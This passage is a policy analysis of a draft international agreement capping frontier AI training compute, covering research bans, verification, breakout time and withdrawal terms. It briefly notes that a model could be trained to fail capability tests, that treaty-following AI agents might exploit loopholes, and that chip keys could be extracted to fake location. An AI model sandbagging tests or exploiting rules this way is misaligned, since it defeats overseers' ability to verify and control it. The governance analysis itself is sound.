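The draft also leaves existing chips in use, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring, the weaker option, so that people could keep using today's AI services.

### A limit that tightens

The next change accounts for algorithmic efficiency: "The limit falls each year by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency." If the compute needed for a given result drops to a third every year, holding capability constant requires a limit of 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. The limit on undeclared chips has to shrink at the same rate.

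| Years after signature | Limit that holds capability constant, in FLOP | Time 16 undeclared H100s need to match a 10²⁴ run from year 0 | H100s that could stay undeclared if that time is to remain two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | None |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | None |

Tightening the limits therefore works for a few years. After that, governments would have to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

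A fixed schedule could also make the limit far too strict or far too loose. Suppose the limit falls to a third of its previous level every year, but the compute needed for a given result halves only every 14 months, the slow end of the measured range. After four years, the limit would be more than seven times stricter than necessary. If the compute needed halved every five months instead, the limit would by then be almost ten times too loose.

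Measuring the gain avoids this problem. Article XIII of the draft lets the agreement's technical body test models trained within the limits to learn what capabilities a given amount of compute can now produce. But developers would know that a strong result leads to a lower limit, so they would have a reason to keep their best methods out of the tested models.

The default when the parties disagree also matters. In the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either can restore the looser threshold by withholding consent. A safer clause would lower the threshold automatically unless both governments agreed to suspend the reduction. That would be harder to sign, because each government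 would be accepting future limits it could not block alone.

When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still described their proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today". At the threefold yearly gains they estimate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit now achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when they wrote the draft. That is the compute they attribute to DeepSeek-V3, which they considered near the state of the art in August 2025.

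### Limits on research

The limit cannot be lowered forever, so the draft also restricts the research that makes lowering it necessary. Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites or getting around the thresholds, and better AI chips. The technical body sorts this research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

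Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for this one. Steady progress would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. Sudden progress would give little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once. An approach to AI other than today's neural networks might need so little compute that limits on chips would not matter.

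Their main legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The comparison is also weak because the American government ran the early nuclear programme, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades.

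Information controls can also be evaded. American export rules in the 1990s restricted encryption software but not printed books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning its code from books that its supporters had exported legally.

Another objection is that permitted research overlaps with forbidden research. A better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train any model. Safety research has the same problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human judgements, partly as safety work, and it later helped make ChatGPT commercially useful. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledged that benign and dangerous AI activities are hard to tell apart.

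Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce the ban. Dodge and Hochberg argue that engineering talent is not open to inspection, and this applies even more strongly to ideas. Scher and colleagues reply that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That was a reasonable reply in 2025, but AI models now do a growing share of the research at these companies, so monitoring researchers covers less of the work. The draft also lets companies keep running existing models, based on an August 2025 assessment that those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much.

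Governments could also use the tracking of researchers for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this, but expect a worse outcome if a private company builds superintelligence and one to ten people end up controlling it. Readers who think that outcome is unlikely will find this argument much less persuasive. The case for the research limits is strong only if superintelligence is both close and very dangerous, but without those limits a compute cap would mainly delay superintelligence.

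### Adding capability and purpose

A third change adds a ban on models with certain abilities: "Nor shall any party keep in use a model, whatever its training compute, that passes the agreed tests for designing biological weapons, breaking into protected networks or conducting AI research unaided." This would cover a small model trained to imitate a large one, and a model trained below the compute cap that better algorithms had made dangerous.

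Naming particular abilities works better than defining superintelligence. Article II of the draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition avoids the loophole in the phrase "all cognitive tasks", but nobody could safely run the test that would settle a dispute over whether a system meets it.

Capability tests come after training, when someone could already copy the model. A low score may only mean that the testers did not know how to draw out the model's full ability, and Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Developers could also train a model to fail the test, or design it to score just below the threshold. Capability tests are therefore best used to add restrictions, and a low score should not exempt a model from the compute limit.

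A purpose clause modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could help by forbidding large training runs unless the data and design fit a declared, specific application. Inspectors can tell a general model from one trained only on protein structures or driving footage because the training data are different, though they cannot tell whether a general model is meant for safety research or commercial use. The clause would hurt companies that find a general model does the specific job better.

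### A closed list of permitted uses

The draft lets the technical body exempt projects such as medical tools, driverless cars and AI safety tests, along with "other activities deemed safe" by the body's head. Exempt projects may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The "other activities" category makes the list of exemptions open-ended, so it can become a loophole.

In the main draft, either the United States or China can veto an exemption. *If Anyone Builds It* instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. A veto lets each power stop the other's projects, but the two could also trade approvals. The larger council makes such deals harder, though neither power is likely to accept rules that let others outvote it.

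The fourth change closes the list of permitted purposes: "Training above the limit is lawful only for a purpose named in the annex, at a declared site, for a fixed term, and the model may not leave that site." Adding a purpose would require changing the annex, and each exemption would expire unless the parties renewed it. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to apply repeatedly for permission to use CFCs in asthma inhalers, until manufacturers had substitutes. The drawback is that a hospital with a valuable new use for a large model would have to wait for diplomats to approve it.

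Closing the list would not settle the hardest case, a defensive model that could also be used to attack. It would only require a government that wants such a model to name it, keep it in one place and ask again when the term ends. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft has no general exemption for national security. But it allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites, which would give governments an obvious reason to call a site sensitive.

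### Clauses against circumvention

To counter evasion, Búzás proposes that negotiators write a treaty's purpose into its operative text, add a broad clause against evasion, and leave interpretation to courts or other third parties that read the text in light of that purpose. He thinks the drafting needs an independent interpreter, because otherwise each government interprets its own promises. He concedes that this approach gives the interpreter room for arbitrary decisions and leaves states less certain of what the law requires.

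The draft's anti-evasion wording mostly bans specific tricks. Parties may not split up, conceal or reassign chips to escape the cluster limit, or rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Such clauses are clear, but they cover only tricks someone thought of in advance.

In SALT II, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The United States wanted to keep sharing weapons technology with its NATO allies, so it told them that this clause added nothing to the treaty's specific obligations. With no outside interpreter, each party could decide for itself what the broad clause meant.

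Tax law has a more usable model. Under a 2017 convention that more than 100 jurisdictions have signed, a company loses a tax treaty's benefit if getting it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless granting the benefit fits the treaty's object and purpose. Officials may infer the purpose from the facts, without an admission from the company. China has joined the convention, but the United States has not.

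A fifth change could borrow that test: "No party shall use or permit an arrangement if one of its principal purposes is to obtain capability that these limits exist to prevent." Two companies that each add 30 percent to the same model, under contracts that make no other commercial sense, would fail this test. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP would pass, since the treaty requires developers to stay below the limit. The clause would leave honest developers unsure what is allowed and make it easier for hostile governments to accuse others of violations. A tax authority can apply such a test because a court can overrule it, so an AI agreement would need some substitute for the court.

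### Who interprets and amends

The last change creates a body that can interpret the text and amend its numbers. In the draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions and thresholds, and any council member can veto them. The technical body also tells researchers who ask in advance whether their work is restricted, which removes some of the uncertainty that broad wording creates. Amendments to the agreement itself take effect once the council agrees, so the United States and China could change every other party's obligations.

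This makes the text quick to change, but it lacks the independent interpreter in Búzás's remedy, because the two governments with the most to gain from evasion would make the final decision on what counts as evasion. They are unlikely to delegate that decision fully to a court, since neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A more modest clause could let an independent panel rule on narrow technical questions, such as whether two runs belong to the same model, and require the disputed activity to stop until the panel rules. Delay would then hurt the government that wants to exploit the ambiguity, although a rival could raise disputes in bad faith to force a pause.

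In 2026 several international lawyers argued for binding rules. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that states can constrain development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

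If Martin and Kelly are right that restraint is rational, agreement should be easier, but the temptation to evade it depends on why restraint is rational. A government that fears its own advanced AI gains nothing from a loophole, but one that fears only its rival's AI does best by finding a lawful way to continue while the rival stops.

Other legal scholars focus on institutions. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog discusses China's July 2025 proposal for an international AI organisation and argues for a body dedicated to AI, as the IAEA is to nuclear energy. The law journal article *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether international law should govern AI at all.

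*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design AI agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. It lists the exploitation of legal loopholes, by states or their AI agents, among the hurdles facing AI agreements. An agent that read the treaty literally would leave all its gaps open and might be better than a lawyer at finding them. If it instead read the treaty in light of its purpose, it would be doing the job that Búzás gives to a court, but the government that trained the agent would have chosen how it interprets the text.

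## Inspection, response and exit in a frontier AI agreement

If the United States and China signed the redrafted clause and let inspectors into every large data centre, the inspectors would correctly report that a company that trained a model with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP had stayed under the limit. They would report the same of a government that bought a million chips to run chatbots, and of a laboratory that spent the year making its training methods three times as efficient. Inspection can expose secret violations, but a government can still get around the limit openly.

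Better inspection may even push governments towards evasion, because in the earlier payoff comparison a higher chance of detection lowers the value of secret violation but not of evasion. Inspectors would therefore also have to measure readiness, meaning how quickly each party could pass the limit.

### Breakout time for a training run

Breakout time carries over fairly directly from nuclear policy, because a large training run takes a fixed amount of computation. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100,000 chips could each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training used half of that capacity, a run of that size would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A million chips would finish it in about 12 days.

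Both figures shrink even when everyone obeys the cap, because algorithms improve and companies keep buying chips for their customers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements in training and counts how many of them developers could still have found under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

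The table shows the breakout time for the same result, assuming that the compute it requires falls by two-thirds every year. In the last column, the number of chips also doubles every six months, as the economist Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

| Years after signature | 100,000 chips, number fixed | 100,000 chips at signature, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 days | 116 days |
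| 1 | 39 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 13 days | 19 hours |

These are minimum times, which leave out the later stages of training and any preparation a state has not already done within the cap.

If negotiators wanted a breakout time of one year, as the Obama administration did for Iran, each party could keep only about 32,000 such chips at signature. That is less than a third of the cluster xAI built in Memphis in 2024, and no government with an AI industry would accept such a limit. It might be easier to let companies keep chips that cannot train large models. The *Summary* from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, suggests chips built only to run finished models, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need fast exchange. Inspectors would then count only the chips that can train together, though they still could not measure what engineers have learned.

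### How long the others need

As with Iran, breakout time matters mainly relative to how fast others can respond. Gan models two countries that have both paused, with the follower six months behind the leader. (Finke puts the real gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months.) If the follower secretly carried on, it would need 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But chips accumulate during the pause, so a secret programme that starts after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed.

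Gan then works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. With invented payoffs, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and both get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection, q, reaches about 32 percent, where q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 2.5. As catch-up time falls, inspectors have fewer months to detect cheating, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive to keep that chance at 32 percent.

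| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Chance of detection needed each month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last nearly 32 months, while at double the cost no agreement could begin. If both sides also committed to the same safety research and verified it, the agreement would be worth more to keep and would last about 25 months instead of 19. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could begin at the original monitoring cost.

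Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves. The calculation also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the same model a leader that resumed on schedule would still reach the final milestone first. The direction of change is more reliable because it follows from chips accumulating while AI models stop advancing.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal with China. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls the chips that accumulate "dry tinder" and warns that a badly run pause could make later progress faster and more dangerous.

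### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides verification into checking that known data centres do only what their owners declare and checking that nobody is hiding others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study the first job under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites. They still conclude that rules on data-centre computing, which are not verifiable today, could become so after a few years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

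*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates export-control verification methods that inspectors could also use for a treaty. The table combines these ratings.

| Method | What it checks | How soon | Intrusion | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Almost immediately | Physical access to data centres | MIRI |
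| Video inspection | The same | Already fairly established | Fairly high, but only during set-up | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Rough location of the chip | New, but feasible with existing technology | None | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Violations of any kind | With little preparation | Foreign questioning of staff, and spying | Baker and colleagues |
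| Devices attached to network cables | Whether chips did only the declared work | Perhaps several months to build, longer to install widely | Low, if the devices keep only coded records | Harack and colleagues |
| New security features inside chips | The same, in more detail | Several years | Requires trust in the chip's maker | Harack and colleagues |

Many of the technical methods could still fail against a determined state. MIRI notes that a well-resourced attacker could extract a current chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. They cannot say how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

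*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a network device that could allow checks without revealing secrets. It would record a timestamped, coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If asked, the owner would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues would run this comparison in a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded, so that neither saw the other's data. Nobody has yet built such a system at scale.

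Hidden sites are harder to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that outsiders can mostly detect facilities with capacity equal to about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but that detection gets much worse below that size. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, but would need more than three years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore easily break the cap but could not soon reach the frontier, at least until better algorithms reduce the compute a frontier run needs.

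Limits on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan what people ask AI models to do and flag forbidden research. Running a model takes few chips, so inspectors could trust this method only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

Hiring inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

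### What inspection gives away

A state may be unwilling to undergo even reliable inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could exploit what it learns in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In a simplified version of their model that does not discount future payoffs, a state keeps the deal if [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k. Here λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, which makes the right side 0.8. If τ is 0.2, the left side is 0.56 and the state cheats.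 If inspectors raise τ to 0.4, the left side is 0.92 and the deal holds. But suppose the inspectors' knowledge also gives their own government an advantage in a conflict, and it therefore wants an extra 0.5 to stay in the deal. Only 1.5 of S then remains for the inspected state, so the left side falls to 0.69 and the deal fails.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. By their account, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. Coe and Vaynman think the limits on capital ships avoided this dispute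 because spies could verify compliance.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the network carries. The answers would also show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

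Inspections that measure readiness disclose more than inspections that only check compliance. Inspectors could report compliance with a yes or a no and keep the details confidential, but a readiness report has to include details. Coarse reporting would help, for example if inspectors announced only whether a party's breakout time was above or below 90 days.

Daley wants monitoring systems that can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected party verify what the systems collected. Daley concedes that whether this would work against a state is still conjecture. Better analysis can also make agreement harder. If AI can infer more from the same monitoring data, the inspected state will offer less data, the other government will be less certain of compliance, and its domestic critics will demand more access.

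### Responding to lawful conduct

A party could obey every limit in an agreement while its breakout time falls from four months to two weeks. The others could not punish it for a breach, because it would not have committed one. They could protest, as the United States did over the SS-19, or leave. The agreement could also give them steps between protest and withdrawal.

Consultation is the mildest response. A party whose readiness changes sharply would have to explain why within a set time, perhaps 30 days. There may be an innocent reason, such as a new group of customers. The deadline is meant to prevent long disputes like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which lasted six years.

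If the other parties were not satisfied with the explanation, they could match the step. Under a similar clause in the London naval treaty of 1930, a party that felt threatened by warships built outside the treaty's ceilings could exceed its own ceilings after giving its reasons, and the others could then raise theirs in proportion. Under an AI agreement, if one party added 200,000 chips capable of training, the others could add the same number. Matching removes the first party's advantage but leaves the world with more chips, so it works best as a threat.

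Agreed triggers avoid that problem. The agreement could require any party whose breakout time fell below 90 days to switch off enough chips, under inspection, to bring it back to 90, and could loosen the other parties' limits if that party refused. Triggers also spare governments from accusing one another, but they need continuous monitoring, since a million chips could finish the run in 12 days and monthly visits might miss it. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden run provides "information, not a warning" if developers have already trained and copied the model, and suggests penalties such as extra inspections or suspended market access.

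A government must also be willing to carry out the response it threatens. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates of risk, Gan finds that a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume its programme in response to cheating, so its threat to do so is not a deterrent. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. A government that is seriously afraid of AI therefore needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to impose.

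### Leaving the agreement

The notice period for withdrawal determines how much warning the other parties get. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begins to build a data centre. At the fastest pace so far, building it would take about four months, so a signatory that wants to stay ahead must be free to act by then. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so roughly seven in ten of them require longer notice.

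Finke's reasoning is about protecting the party that leaves, but the remaining parties need protection too. If the leaver waits until its four-month notice (about 122 days) expires and then trains on 100,000 chips, the others have about 238 days between the announcement and the finished run, or 133 if it has a million chips. A party that cheated and started training on the day it gave notice would need about 116 days with 100,000 chips, finishing six days before the notice expired, and 12 days with a million.

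The other parties could use the notice period to prepare runs of their own. If they have as many chips as the leaver, they can start and finish on the same days as the leaver. If the leaver has a million chips and they have 100,000, they finish 104 days later. Four months' notice is therefore reasonable if the parties are equally ready, but too short if one is far ahead. Inspections and a freeze on new chips until the notice expires would make it safer, since a party can use the notice period to build up, as Japan did when it designed the Yamato battleships during its two years' notice under the Washington treaty.

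Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. This would protect the remaining parties, but a government that leaves because it wants advanced AI is unlikely to cooperate. Their draft would also let the remaining parties take "Protective Actions" against a former party that engaged in dangerous AI activities, but only a strong coalition could take them against the United States or China.

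Long notice has other advantages. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that it encourages states to join, partly because it reduces the risk that others will suddenly leave to exploit them. It also leaves time for a country's politics to change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but under its terms the withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. His successor rejoined 107 days later, though the United States has since withdrawn again. But few governments would accept such a long delay if they feared that a rival was about to build much stronger AI.

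If an outside country approached the limit, the parties could raise it together. None would then need to leave in a hurry, so they might accept a longer notice period for withdrawal. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Finke also recommends that the agreement end after five years unless the parties extend it by two years or agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. Developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last years preparing, which Finke acknowledges would make the limits harder to enforce.

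### The dispute over signing at all

Some analysts think the United States should not sign any such agreement. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before a meeting between Trump and Xi, supports talks and crisis channels but warns that treaty limits bind the party that honours them and favour the one that defects. Its two examples are Japan's exit from the naval treaties, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits, and the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. The paper adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

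Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, rely on different precedents: German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations of nuclear treaties, and the American Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear technology that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They argue that China wants limits because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. Another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiations.

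The naval precedent supports R Street's argument less than R Street suggests. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal, so the other navies had a warning, and Congress had already chosen to build fewer ships than the treaties allowed. The biological precedent is stronger, but the United States had given up its germ weapons before the convention existed, so the treaty did not make it give up a programme it wanted. The convention also had no inspectors, which is an argument for including them in an AI agreement. On the comparison with tonnage, FLOP are a poor measure of what a model can do, but a large training run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can count.

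Dodge and Hochberg's point about courts is harder to answer, because a Chinese company that broke a limit with its government's approval would have little to fear from Chinese judges. Inspectors would have to make up for that, and Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification of an adversary is almost impossible. They observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. That is a good objection to rules on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on training.

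Supporters of an agreement concede that the United States would lose its lead and risk leaking secrets, but they consider an unrestrained race more dangerous. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that once inspectors can examine what chips are doing, they could audit the largest jobs and stop AI systems from designing their successors without human control. An article in War on the Rocks, responding to scepticism about arms control in general, argues that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Daley suggests starting with a weaker bargain in which each side declares large runs in advance and allows monitoring but accepts no ceiling. This would preserve the freedom to build that R Street wants while giving both governments some warning.

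In Gan's model, the denial of chips and talent that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would also help an agreement, because it gives inspectors more time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over chip-making will last five to ten years. If those are right, a government that refuses to negotiate now may have to negotiate later with less to offer.
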